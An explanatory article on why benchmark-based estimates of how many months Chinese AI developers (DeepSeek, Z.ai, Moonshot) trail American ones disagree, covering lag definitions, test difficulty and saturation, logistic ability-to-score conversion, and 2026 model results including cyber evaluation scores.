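# Why benchmarks disagree about how far one AI developer trails another

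## How a difference in test scores becomes a lag in months

Researchers compare AI models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. From the scores, analysts estimate how far one developer trails another. They usually state this as a lag, a length of time such as six months. In 2026 most estimates compare the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI with the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The American companies hold the frontier, the best score that any publicly released model has reached by a given date. Their leading models are closed, so customers can use them only through the developer's service. The Chinese companies mostly publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

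Estimates of the lag for the same model can differ by a factor of four. DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, and its own test results put the model level with American models that were about two months old. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, ran different tests and matched V4 Pro to OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then about eight months old (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek's technical paper gives a lag of three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

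### The main kinds of test

Seven kinds of benchmark recur in these comparisons, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes several of them in detail.

- Knowledge questions: GPQA Diamond consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.
- Competition mathematics: tests in the style of the AIME, an American contest for strong high-school students, pose short problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.
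- Research mathematics: FrontierMath, from the research group Epoch AI, consists of mostly unpublished problems, the hardest of them close to the work of professional mathematicians.
- Software engineering: on SWE-bench Verified the model receives a real code repository and a description of a problem with it, and has to change the code so that the relevant tests pass.
- Agentic work: in an agentic benchmark the model uses tools over many steps to finish a task, rather than answering one question. On CAISI's PortBench, for instance, it rewrites a command-line program in another programming language. PortBench is also a private benchmark: CAISI has not published the tasks, so developers cannot readily train on them.
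- Cyber tasks: CTF-Archive consists of 285 "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden string. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also runs whole simulated attacks on computer networks, one of them 32 steps long.
- Human preference rankings: these have no answer key. People compare the output of two models and vote for the better one, and a formula turns the votes into ratings. On WebDev Arena the outputs are web pages.

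Scores from different tests do not share a unit. One more correct answer in a hundred may reflect very little progress on an easy test but a year of progress on a hard one, so a gap in percent means little by itself. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Chinese models trailed American ones by 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. The gap is clearly narrowing, but analysts convert scores into time because 6% could amount to three weeks of progress or nine months.

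### Counting the months

The leader is the developer that reached a level first, and the follower is the one that reached it later. The follower's lag on a test is the time between the release of its model and the release of the leader's first model that scored at least as high.

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. Epoch AI counts it among the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and it passed several score levels on various benchmarks ahead of any rival. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025, and R1 passed several of the same levels. From 12 September to 20 January is 130 days, or about 4.3 months, and that is the lag at those levels. (The example comes from a comparison of open and closed models on 17 benchmarks.)

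The scores are used only to choose which two dates to subtract. OpenAI had followed o1-preview with the full o1 on 17 December 2024. If R1 had scored just high enough on some test to pass a level that only o1 had reached, the lag for that level would have been 34 days instead of 130. A difference of a point or two, which is within the margin of error on many tests, can change the lag by months.

Two models also rarely get exactly the same score. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, lists three ways to estimate the lag when scores don't match. Analysts can compare the follower's model with the leader's model that scored just above it, which makes the lag look short, or with the one that scored just below it, which makes the lag look long. They can also fit a smooth trend line to each side's scores and measure the distance between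 the lines. scaling01 prefers trend lines because they even out the irregular timing of releases, but concedes that they also hide a sudden jump by either side.

The measured lag depends on the rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another. Epoch AI measured how far the best open-weight models trailed closed ones between January and May 2026 on its composite index, which merges many benchmarks into one number. Using the same models and scores, it found a lag of four months if an open model had caught up as soon as the closed one was no longer significantly better, and six months if the open model's estimated score had to be strictly higher.

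A model's capabilities exist before its release date. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's staff had access to the company's Mythos Preview model from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch on 7 April. When a leading developer holds back its best model, release dates make its lead look smaller than it is.

### Looking back and looking ahead

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 4.3 months later, on 20 January 2025. Looking back from R1's release, 4.3 months is how long ago OpenAI had reached the level DeepSeek had now reached. This is the backward-looking lag. The forward-looking lag is the time DeepSeek would need, starting from o1-preview's release, to reach the level OpenAI had that day. It is also 4.3 months, but nobody could have measured it in September 2024 because R1 did not yet exist.

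Analysts can observe only the backward-looking lag, because both of its dates are in the past. The forward-looking lag is a forecast. The two can differ because the first depends on how fast the leader has moved and the second on how fast the follower will move. Suppose the follower is ten points behind. If the leader has been gaining two points a month, it was at the follower's present level five months ago. If the follower gains one point a month from now on, it will need ten months to reach the leader's present level.

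Past catch-up times are a poor substitute for a forecast because their average leaves out the levels that the leader has reached but no follower has yet matched. Those levels may turn out to have the longest catch-up times.

The backward-looking and forward-looking lags differ in scaling01's estimates for Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026. The backward-looking estimate put the model 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the American frontier. For the forward-looking estimate, scaling01 extended the trend of Chinese models and projected that they would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its launch, with a range from under nine months to over fourteen. That forecast assumes that the trend holds and uses a score for Mythos Preview that scaling01 had to convert from another scale. In published estimates, "lag" without an adjective usually means the backward-looking kind.

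### Companies, countries and open weights

Headlines often treat three separate comparisons as one: a company against a company, China against the United States, and open-weight models against closed ones.

A country's frontier is the best score of any company in it, and the leading company can change from month to month. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes three American frontier companies competing against a changing group of dozens of Chinese ones. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 led the Chinese models in June 2026, and Kimi K3 led them in July. China's lag can therefore shrink in a month when Z.ai's lag grows.

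On a given test, China's lag behind the United States can never be longer than that of any one Chinese company, because the country's score is the highest of its companies' scores. A Chinese company's lag behind the United States as a whole is at least as long as its lag behind OpenAI alone, because another American company may have reached the same level first. One also cannot tell from national figures where individual companies in the leading country stand. On one widely used index, scaling01 found Google already behind Chinese models in July 2026, while the United States as a whole was still ahead.

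AISI treats the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones in cyber skills as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models before similar abilities become available to anyone, without the developer's safeguards. This comparison currently largely matches the one between Chinese and American models because, as Epoch AI points out, nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the frontier American ones are closed. Exceptions include Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which was offered only as a hosted service, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which is open-weight.

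The overlap between Chinese and open-weight models was less complete in the past, which helps explain two averages that seem contradictory. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a low of four and a high of fourteen. It also found that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of three months over nearly the same period, from January 2023 to October 2025. Some of the strongest open-weight models of 2023 and early 2024 were Meta's Llama models, which are American, so they shortened the open-weight lag but not the Chinese one. Differences in the matching rule may explain some of the remaining gap between the averages.

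### Why two tests can give different lags

Even with the comparison settled, the estimated lag varies from test to test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists open models as trailing closed ones by four months on Epoch's overall index (May 2026), about seven months in reasoning about furniture assembly (September), and six to seven months in cyber capabilities (October). Some of that spread may be change over time. There are four possible explanations for the rest, each with its own prediction.

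The tests may differ in difficulty. When a test is so easy that two unequal models both get almost everything right, it is saturated and no longer separates them. If that is the cause, an apparent tie should disappear on a harder test in the same domain. CAISI's software results for DeepSeek V4 Pro roughly fit this pattern. The model scored 74% on SWE-bench Verified, not far below the 81% of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but 44% on PortBench, where GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

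A follower may also really be close behind in one domain and far behind in another. If so, independent tests within a domain should agree. The cyber results for GLM-5.2 partly fit this pattern. CAISI and AISI tested the model separately, AISI on short, narrow tasks, and both found it about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, then four months old. CAISI's tests across all domains matched it to an older model, from December 2025. These results suggest that GLM-5.2 is relatively strong in cyber. But AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also reports that on its long simulated attacks GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of nearly seven months. AISI gives this result less weight because it comes from fewer tests. AISI also cannot tell whether the model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not sustain a plan over so many steps.

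Specialization is a more specific claim than a difference in ability, because it includes a cause. If a developer directed its training towards certain tasks, its model's strengths should match the developer's stated priorities. The developer needs to have stated them before the scores came in, because anyone can find a priority to fit a strength afterwards. Z.ai titled its announcement of GLM-5.2 "Built for Long-Horizon Tasks", so we would expect a smaller lag on long tasks than on short ones. AISI's cyber results suggest the opposite, though Z.ai reported no cyber results and may not have had hacking in mind.

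A developer can also specialize in the well-known benchmarks. The newsletter Interconnects AI presumes that the leading Chinese developers focus on benchmarks slightly more than the closed American ones, but calls it naive to attribute their success to that alone. It names two unusual tests on which open-weight models are very far behind: WeirdML, which poses novel machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles.

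The remaining possible explanation is the testing conditions. Evaluators run a model inside a harness, which is the software, tools, prompts and token budget they give it (tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes). If testing conditions explain the disagreement, the lag should vary with how a test is run and not with its subject. For its mathematics tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai supplied, and found that scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. GLM-5.2 finished within three points of every other model in CAISI's comparison on those tests, so the wording of the prompt affected scores more than the choice of model did.

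A single result often fits more than one of these explanations. PortBench is harder than SWE-bench Verified, but it is also private, so DeepSeek's V4 Pro could have scored poorly there either because the tasks are hard or because it could not train on them. CTF-Archive helps separate the two because it is hard but public. V4 Pro trailed there too, with an estimated 32% against 71% for GPT-5.5. This supports the difficulty explanation, but cyber and software engineering are different subjects, and V4 Pro may be weaker at one of them.

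## What different tests say about DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot

The leading Chinese model in 2026 was first DeepSeek's V4 Pro (April), then Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (June), then Moonshot's Kimi K3 (July). V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 kept up with the best American models in competition mathematics but mostly fell behind on long tasks with tools. Kimi K3 beat nearly every American model on some of those long tasks but did poorly in research mathematics.

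### DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026

CAISI ran V4 Pro on nine benchmarks it had chosen beforehand, so it could not pick out the ones on which the model did badly. The strongest American model in the comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, was about as new as V4 Pro. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent benchmarking firm, published its analysis of the GPT-5.5 launch on 23 April. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about two months older. All scores are percentages.

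| Test | Subject | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 96 | 94 | 99 |
| FrontierScience | Science problems | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | 90 | 91 | 96 |
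| SWE-bench Verified | Software engineering | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 32 | 46 | 71 |

V4 Pro scored within seven points of GPT-5.5 on six tests and at least 33 points below it on the other three.

The mathematics tests are short. OTIS-AIME has 30 problems, PUMaC has 55 and SMT has 58. V4 Pro trails by three points on OTIS-AIME, which is one problem, so that test shows hardly any gap to convert into months of lag.

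V4 Pro roughly fits the common summary that Chinese models are good at mathematics and weak at agentic work, with two exceptions. It was also weak on ARC-AGI-2, which isn't agentic. Each puzzle in that test shows a few grids before and after a change, and the model has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. V4 Pro came fairly close on SWE-bench Verified, which is agentic.

Anthropic had Opus 4.6 by February, and it scored 14 to 17 points higher than V4 Pro on ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and CTF-Archive, so V4 Pro trailed by at least two months on each test. The true lag is probably a good deal longer, since CAISI's overall estimate put V4 Pro eight months behind.

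CAISI also tested GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller and cheaper OpenAI model, which scored 41% on PortBench and 32% on CTF-Archive. DeepSeek's flagship, V4 Pro, was about level with it on these two tests and beat it by seven points on OTIS-AIME. V4 Pro's 32% on CTF-Archive is less certain than the other scores, because CAISI ran only some of the puzzles and estimated its results on the rest.

### GLM-5.2, June 2026

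Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. CAISI gave it eight of the same tests and replaced ARC-AGI-2 with ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. Its 41 tasks measure how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. The scores for Opus 4.6 come from CAISI's earlier evaluation of V4 Pro, which did not include ExploitBench.

| Test | GLM-5.2 (16 June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Claude Mythos Preview (7 April) | GPT-5.5 (23 April) | Claude Opus 4.8 (28 May) |
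|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 98 | 96 | 97 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 99 | 92 | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| SMT 2025 | 98 | 94 | 95 | 99 | 96 |
| FrontierScience | 75 | 72 | 83 | 79 | 80 |
| GPQA Diamond | 91 | 91 | 93 | 96 | 91 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75 | 79 | 90 | 81 | 87 |
| PortBench | 42 | 60 | 80 | 78 | 61 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39 | 46 | 66 | 71 | 48 |
| ExploitBench | 21 | – | 57 | 41 | 38 |

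GLM-5.2's results resemble V4 Pro's. It scored three points higher than Mythos Preview on SMT, but 38 points lower on PortBench and 36 points lower on ExploitBench.

GLM-5.2 looks weakest on PortBench, where its rewritten programs passed 42% of CAISI's hidden checks. Opus 4.6, by then four months old, scored 18 points higher, although Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. V4 Pro had scored 44% two months before GLM-5.2, so the two models are level within the margins of error of about five points.

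Results on other agentic tests were much better. GLM-5.2 reached the top of a global ranking in agentic coding, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. DeepLearning.AI's *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that it scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of nine tests weighted towards economically useful work, against 56 for Opus 4.8 and 55 for GPT-5.5. V4 Pro scored 44, seven points below GLM-5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026). On PortBench, GLM-5.2 did no better than V4 Pro.

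The contrast is sharper on GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis's test of realistic office tasks. GLM-5.2 was rated 1,514 on it, slightly above GPT-5.5's 1,494, even though GPT-5.5 scored nearly twice as high as GLM-5.2 on PortBench. Both tests are agentic, but they differ too much for a single lag to describe all agentic work. GDPval-AA ratings come from comparing documents and other finished products, while PortBench scores depend on whether a program behaves correctly when it is run.

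### AISI's cyber tests of both models

Overall, CAISI matched GLM-5.2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025. In cyber, it matched GLM-5.2 to a newer model, Opus 4.6, based on CTF-Archive, ExploitBench and two older benchmarks. GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.6 by seven points on CTF-Archive, so the match may look generous on that benchmark alone.

AISI's own finding that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 is based on 70 short tasks, each of which tests a specific skill. The easiest 18 are for people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest eight would require an expert with ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 matched both Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels of difficulty. If it had learned only the easier tasks, it would have fallen behind on the harder ones. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months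 older.

AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete its 32-step simulated attack. It ran each model ten times and averaged how far the model got. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which is why its lag is almost seven months. V4 Pro did not get as far as Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the leading models in cyber even when it was new. V4 Pro's lag on this test is therefore longer than seven months.

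Both Chinese models were further behind on the long attack than on the short tasks. AISI's other simulated attacks gave broadly similar results.

The lags are shorter than in 2025, when leading open-weight models were six to ten months behind in AISI's internal tests. But GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro had matched only models released up to February 2026. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever measured. AISI warns that its figures don't predict how soon open-weight models will make similar jumps.

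### Kimi K3, July 2026

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. By scaling01's count, this was 49 days after Opus 4.8, 37 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and seven days after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI and Arena, which ranks models by human votes, have each tested K3, and AISI and CAISI tested it together.

| Test | Kimi K3 (16 July 2026) | American models |
|---|---|---|
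| Arena front-end coding (rating) | 1,679 (first) | Claude Fable 5 (9 June): 1,631; GPT-5.6 Sol (9 July): 1,618 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 53% (first) | All lower |
| AA-Briefcase (rating) | 1,543 (second) | Fable 5: 1,574; GPT-5.6 Sol: 1,501; Claude Opus 4.8 (28 May): 1,347 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (rating) | 1,668 | Fable 5: 1,760; Opus 4.8: 1,600; GPT-5.5 (23 April): 1,494 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 57 (third) | Fable 5: 60; GPT-5.6 Sol: 59; Opus 4.8: 56; GPT-5.5: 55 |
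| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 39% | Close to 90% for the best |
| ExploitBench | 32% | 76%, average of leading models |
| 32-step simulated attack | Step 17 on average | Step 28.5, average of leading models |

Arena, AA-Briefcase and GDPval-AA use Elo ratings, a system from chess. The difference between two models' ratings gives the chance that one model's work will beat the other's in a direct comparison. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

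Kimi K3 is the first Chinese model to lead Arena's front-end ranking of web pages, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*, which describes the margin as wide. Its 48-point lead over Fable 5 is clear, but under the Elo formula it means that voters would prefer Kimi K3's page only about 57 times in 100.

AA-Briefcase is probably the more informative result. In this test, the model works through thousands of files to produce spreadsheets, presentations and design mock-ups. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 met 51% of the grading criteria, against 56% for Fable 5 and 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi K3's rating was also 727 points higher than that of Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K2.6, which had 816. The tasks are entirely private, though Moonshot could have trained on similar work.

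Kimi K3's weakest area on AA-Briefcase was presentation, where it was rated 1,471, well below GPT-5.6 Sol's 1,660. This is odd because K3 led the vote on web pages. K3 also took 56 minutes per task, about two and a half times as long as Fable 5.

Two other results support the same conclusion. Artificial Analysis found that Kimi K3 ranked first on AutomationBench-AA, which tests whether a model can automate workflows across business software. scaling01 puts Kimi K3 level with Fable 5 on KernelBench, where models write fast low-level code for AI chips.

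Kimi K3 was at least seven months behind in research mathematics, although it was not behind at all in front-end coding. It solved about 39% of the 50 exceptionally difficult problems in Tier 4 of FrontierMath, while some models from OpenAI and Anthropic came close to 90%, a difference of about 25 problems. Our World in Data notes that a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours and that the hardest take days. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old, was still ahead of Kimi K3 on FrontierMath, according to scaling01.

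AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3's cyber skills in the week after its launch and published the results as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a 32-step simulated attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32%. Unnamed leading American models averaged 76%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Kimi K3 reached the benchmark's highest level on none of the 41 tasks, while the American models reached it on an average of 20.

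The size of the cyber gap is less certain than its direction. Moonshot had not yet released Kimi K3's weights, and the way it hosted the model meant that AISI and CAISI could run only some of their tests. They estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone. Scores on that test also vary between evaluations, but by too little to explain a 44-point gap. GLM-5.2 scored 21% in CAISI's early July report and 24% in the joint assessment two weeks later.

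Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* said that "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone". It relied on Arena's front-end ranking and on its text ranking, in which Kimi K3 had finished ahead of Opus 4.8. Both rankings record human preferences, and neither tests research mathematics or cyber skills. Moonshot's own announcement, *Kimi K3*, was more modest and concedes that the model's overall performance trails Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the model's performance jagged and suspected that it does better on benchmarks than in practical use.

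Moonshot's choice of tests also favoured Kimi K3's strengths. The model beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 counted 12 agentic tests, 12 vision tests and eight coding tests among them, but no serious mathematics and no cybersecurity. Outside testers found Kimi K3 furthest behind in those two areas.

### How much of the pattern really changed

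V4 Pro was level in mathematics but far behind on PortBench, while Kimi K3 was far behind in mathematics but near the top in agentic office work. One has to check which tests the three models had in common before concluding that Chinese models have fundamentally changed.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April) | GLM-5.2 (June) | Kimi K3 (July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 96% | – |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | – | – | About 39% |
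| PortBench | 44% | 42% | – |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 44 | 51 | 57 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (rating) | – | 1,514 | 1,668 |
| ExploitBench | – | 24% | 32% |
| 32-step simulated attack | – | Step 11 | Step 17 |

The apparent decline in mathematics comes from comparing two different tests. CAISI tested V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on PUMaC, a contest for high-school students, while Epoch AI tested Kimi K3 on FrontierMath, whose problems can occupy a professional for days. V4 Pro might well have done just as badly on FrontierMath, and Kimi K3 would probably have done well on PUMaC. These results give no sign that Moonshot sacrificed mathematical ability for something else.

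Moonshot may have been weaker in cyber and mathematical reasoning for some time. When CAISI tested the company's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it found only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's older V3.1 and singled out these two areas, the same ones in which Kimi K3 did worst eight months later.

The improvement in agentic work is better supported, because GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were scored on some of the same tests. On GDPval-AA, GLM-5.2 was 246 points behind Fable 5, released a week earlier, and Kimi K3 was 92 points behind it. GLM-5.2 would win about 20% of direct comparisons with Fable 5, and Kimi K3 about 37%. The gap between the best Chinese model and Fable 5, an American model, shrank by more than half in a month.

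Kimi K3 also got six steps further than GLM-5.2 in the simulated attack, but was still more than 11 steps short of the leading American models. That attack is also long, agentic work, so Kimi K3 caught up in office tasks and web design but not in agentic work as a whole. AISI and CAISI's joint assessment covered only cyber skills and gave no PortBench score, so it doesn't show whether Kimi K3 overcame the weakness in software engineering that CAISI had found in V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

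### Later models, autumn 2026

DeepSeek and Z.ai both improved on their earlier models within months. In August DeepSeek updated V4 Pro, and the new version matched GLM-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index (Willison, 2026). In September DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, which narrowly beat GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work (Peng, *DeepSeek Ships V4.1-Flash, Enflame Goes Public, and Anthropic's New Accusation*, 2026). On 9 October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap between the best US and Chinese models at about 3%, the lowest on record.

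Less than three weeks later, the gap looked about seven times as large. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis introduced version 5 of its index, with harder agentic tasks and more weight on questions or answers that it keeps private. *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that the best American model scored 58 and the best Chinese model 46, a gap of about 21%. The tests had changed and American companies had released new models since the summer, but China's models had not become worse.

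V4.1-Flash narrowly won on a well-known public test but trailed by a wide margin on newer, more demanding ones. On a test of autonomous scientific research, it scored 13%, against 63% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On a test of realistic software engineering, it scored 28%, the best result of any open-weight model at the time, against 46% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. This pattern is closer to that of V4 Pro in April than to that of Kimi K3 in July.

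Kimi K3's score also fell when the index changed. It was 57 points in July, but Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs Kimi K3*, which uses a later version, lists it at 44 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 51. Scores from different versions are therefore not comparable, and only the gap between models on the same version indicates the lag.

On version 5 of the index, the gap between the best American and Chinese scores has grown since October, from 12 points to 18. By early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, while the top Chinese models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and MiniMax-M4 (from MiniMax, another Chinese developer), each scored 47. In little more than a month, the best American score had risen by seven points and the best Chinese score by one. The tests in the index stayed the same over those weeks, so they can't explain the wider gap.

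Of the three companies, Z.ai gained the most over its previous model. GLM-5.4 scored 42, ten points more than GLM-5.3. It is the newest of the three companies' models, but it scored 23 points less than Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November. *11月全球AI发展盘点* (2026), a review by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (新华社), lists GLM-5.4 among November's releases, while Huxiu dates it to 2 December.

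Future cyber comparisons may be harder to interpret. In October Moonshot launched an upgraded Kimi model that is better at coding and financial research, but deliberately limited its ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). If the model scores poorly on a cyber test, the score may reflect that decision, and converting it into months of lag would be a mistake.

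## How a test's difficulty and the pace of progress change the lag

DeepSeek's V4 Pro tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the mathematics contest PUMaC but scored 34 percentage points lower on the programming test PortBench. The difference in ability could be similar on both tests, because a large difference in ability changes the score by only a few points when a test is very easy or very hard. How many months that difference represents depends on how fast the leading models have been improving.

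### From ability to score

Analysts usually assume that a model's chance of solving a task depends on how far its ability exceeds the task's difficulty. CAISI uses the simplest version of this idea:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

Here θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty and p is the chance of success. The graph of p against ability is an S-shaped logistic curve. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. One more unit of ability raises that to 73%, a second to 88%, a third to 95% and a fourth to 98%. The curve is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends.

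Epoch AI fits a similar curve to each benchmark as a whole in its composite index, with one more parameter for the slope. On a benchmark with a steep curve, a little extra ability raises the score a lot, so the test separates models of similar ability well but soon saturates. A benchmark with a shallow curve separates such models less clearly but stays useful over a wider range of ability.

Two models are easier to compare using odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model that solves 80% of tasks has odds of 4. On CAISI's curve, a fixed difference in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor however hard the task is. CAISI reports ability on a scale where a 400-point difference multiplies the odds by ten. The table shows two models 400 points apart, on tests that get easier from top to bottom.

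| Weaker model's score | Stronger model's score | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 8 |
| 10% | 53% | 43 |
| 24% | 76% | 52 |
| 50% | 91% | 41 |
| 90% | 99% | 9 |
| 99% | 99.9% | About 1 |

If tests had unlimited questions and no measurement error, the lag in months would be the same in every row, because an easier test would raise both the follower's score and the score of the leader's earlier model that it matches. But real tests are short, so the weaker model's 99% in the bottom row can't be distinguished from the score of the leader's newest model, or perhaps from that of a model a year older. An analyst who calls this a tie will report no lag, while one who uses a test from the middle of the table will find a long one.

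### Converting GPT-5.5's lead over V4 Pro

On PortBench, GPT-5.5 scored 78%, which gives odds of 78/22, or 3.55. V4 Pro scored 44%, which gives odds of 44/56, or 0.79. GPT-5.5's odds are therefore about 4.5 times as high. The natural logarithm of that ratio, the log-odds difference, is 1.51. A tenfold ratio has a logarithm of 2.30 and corresponds to 400 points, so 1.51 corresponds to about 262 points.

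The next table repeats the calculation for other tests, using CAISI's scores. It also includes OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.4 mini for comparison.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | V4 Pro | V4 Pro's gap in CAISI points | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.4 mini's gap in CAISI points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive (cyber) | 71% | 32% | 287 | 32% | 287 |
| PortBench (software) | 78% | 44% | 262 | 41% | 283 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 81% | 74% | 70 | 73% | 79 |
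| FrontierScience (science) | 79% | 74% | 48 | 74% | 48 |
| PUMaC (mathematics) | 96% | 96% | 0 | 93% | 103 |
| CAISI's overall estimate | 1,260 | 800 | 460 | 749 | 511 |

The overall gap of 460 points means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a typical task are about 14 times V4 Pro's. That is far larger than the gap on any of the five tests in the table.

CAISI gets a larger figure because it fits the curve to individual tasks. A benchmark score averages over tasks of mixed difficulty, which flattens the curve. Suppose half of a test's tasks are easy and half are hard, and one model has ten times another's odds of solving each task. The weaker model solves 91% of the easy tasks and 9% of the hard ones, for a score of 50%. The stronger model solves 99% of the easy tasks and 50% of the hard ones, for a score of 74.5%. Converting only these two scores gives a gap of 186 points, although the models are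 400 points apart. The gap is underestimated because the easy tasks hardly distinguish the models but count for half of each score.

The flattening also helps explain why V4 Pro looks so much closer on SWE-bench Verified than on PortBench. Both are software tests, and neither model scores close to 0% or 100% on either. A difference in average difficulty can't explain the contrast, because the conversion to points already adjusts for difficulty.

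SWE-bench Verified seems to compress the gap for weaker models in general, as a test with a shallow curve would. GPT-5.4 mini is 283 points behind GPT-5.5 on PortBench but only 79 behind on SWE-bench Verified, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's results are nearly the same. DeepSeek may have trained V4 Pro for SWE-bench Verified, which is public and well known, but that wouldn't explain GPT-5.4 mini's results. OpenAI may have trained its small model on similar tasks too, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

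In mathematics, by contrast, V4 Pro tied with GPT-5.5 on PUMaC, and GPT-5.4 mini finished three percentage points behind. But the contest has only 55 problems, so that gap is less than two problems.

### Scores near the ceiling

On SMT, another mathematics contest, GPT-5.5 scored 99% and V4 Pro 96%, a difference of under two of the 58 problems. That difference converts to about 246 points, nearly as much as the gap of 34 percentage points on PortBench does.

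The conversion is unstable because the curve is flat near the top, where a small change in score becomes a large change in points. Using CAISI's scores to one decimal place, 98.7% and 95.7%, reduces the difference to about 213 points. CAISI's standard errors give a 95% margin of roughly 215 points either way, so the true difference could be anywhere from zero to more than 400 points. The corresponding margin on PortBench is about 90 points.

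A perfect score is an even bigger problem because it makes the odds infinite. GPT-5.5 solved all 30 problems on OTIS-AIME, so its measured lead over V4 Pro, which scored 97%, is infinite too. The result shows that GPT-5.5 is good enough to solve all 30, but not how much better than that it might be.

Epoch AI calculates a model's ability in a domain only if the model scored between 5% and 95% on at least two of that domain's benchmarks. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored above 95% on all three of CAISI's mathematics contests, so under this rule neither would get a mathematics score from these contests.

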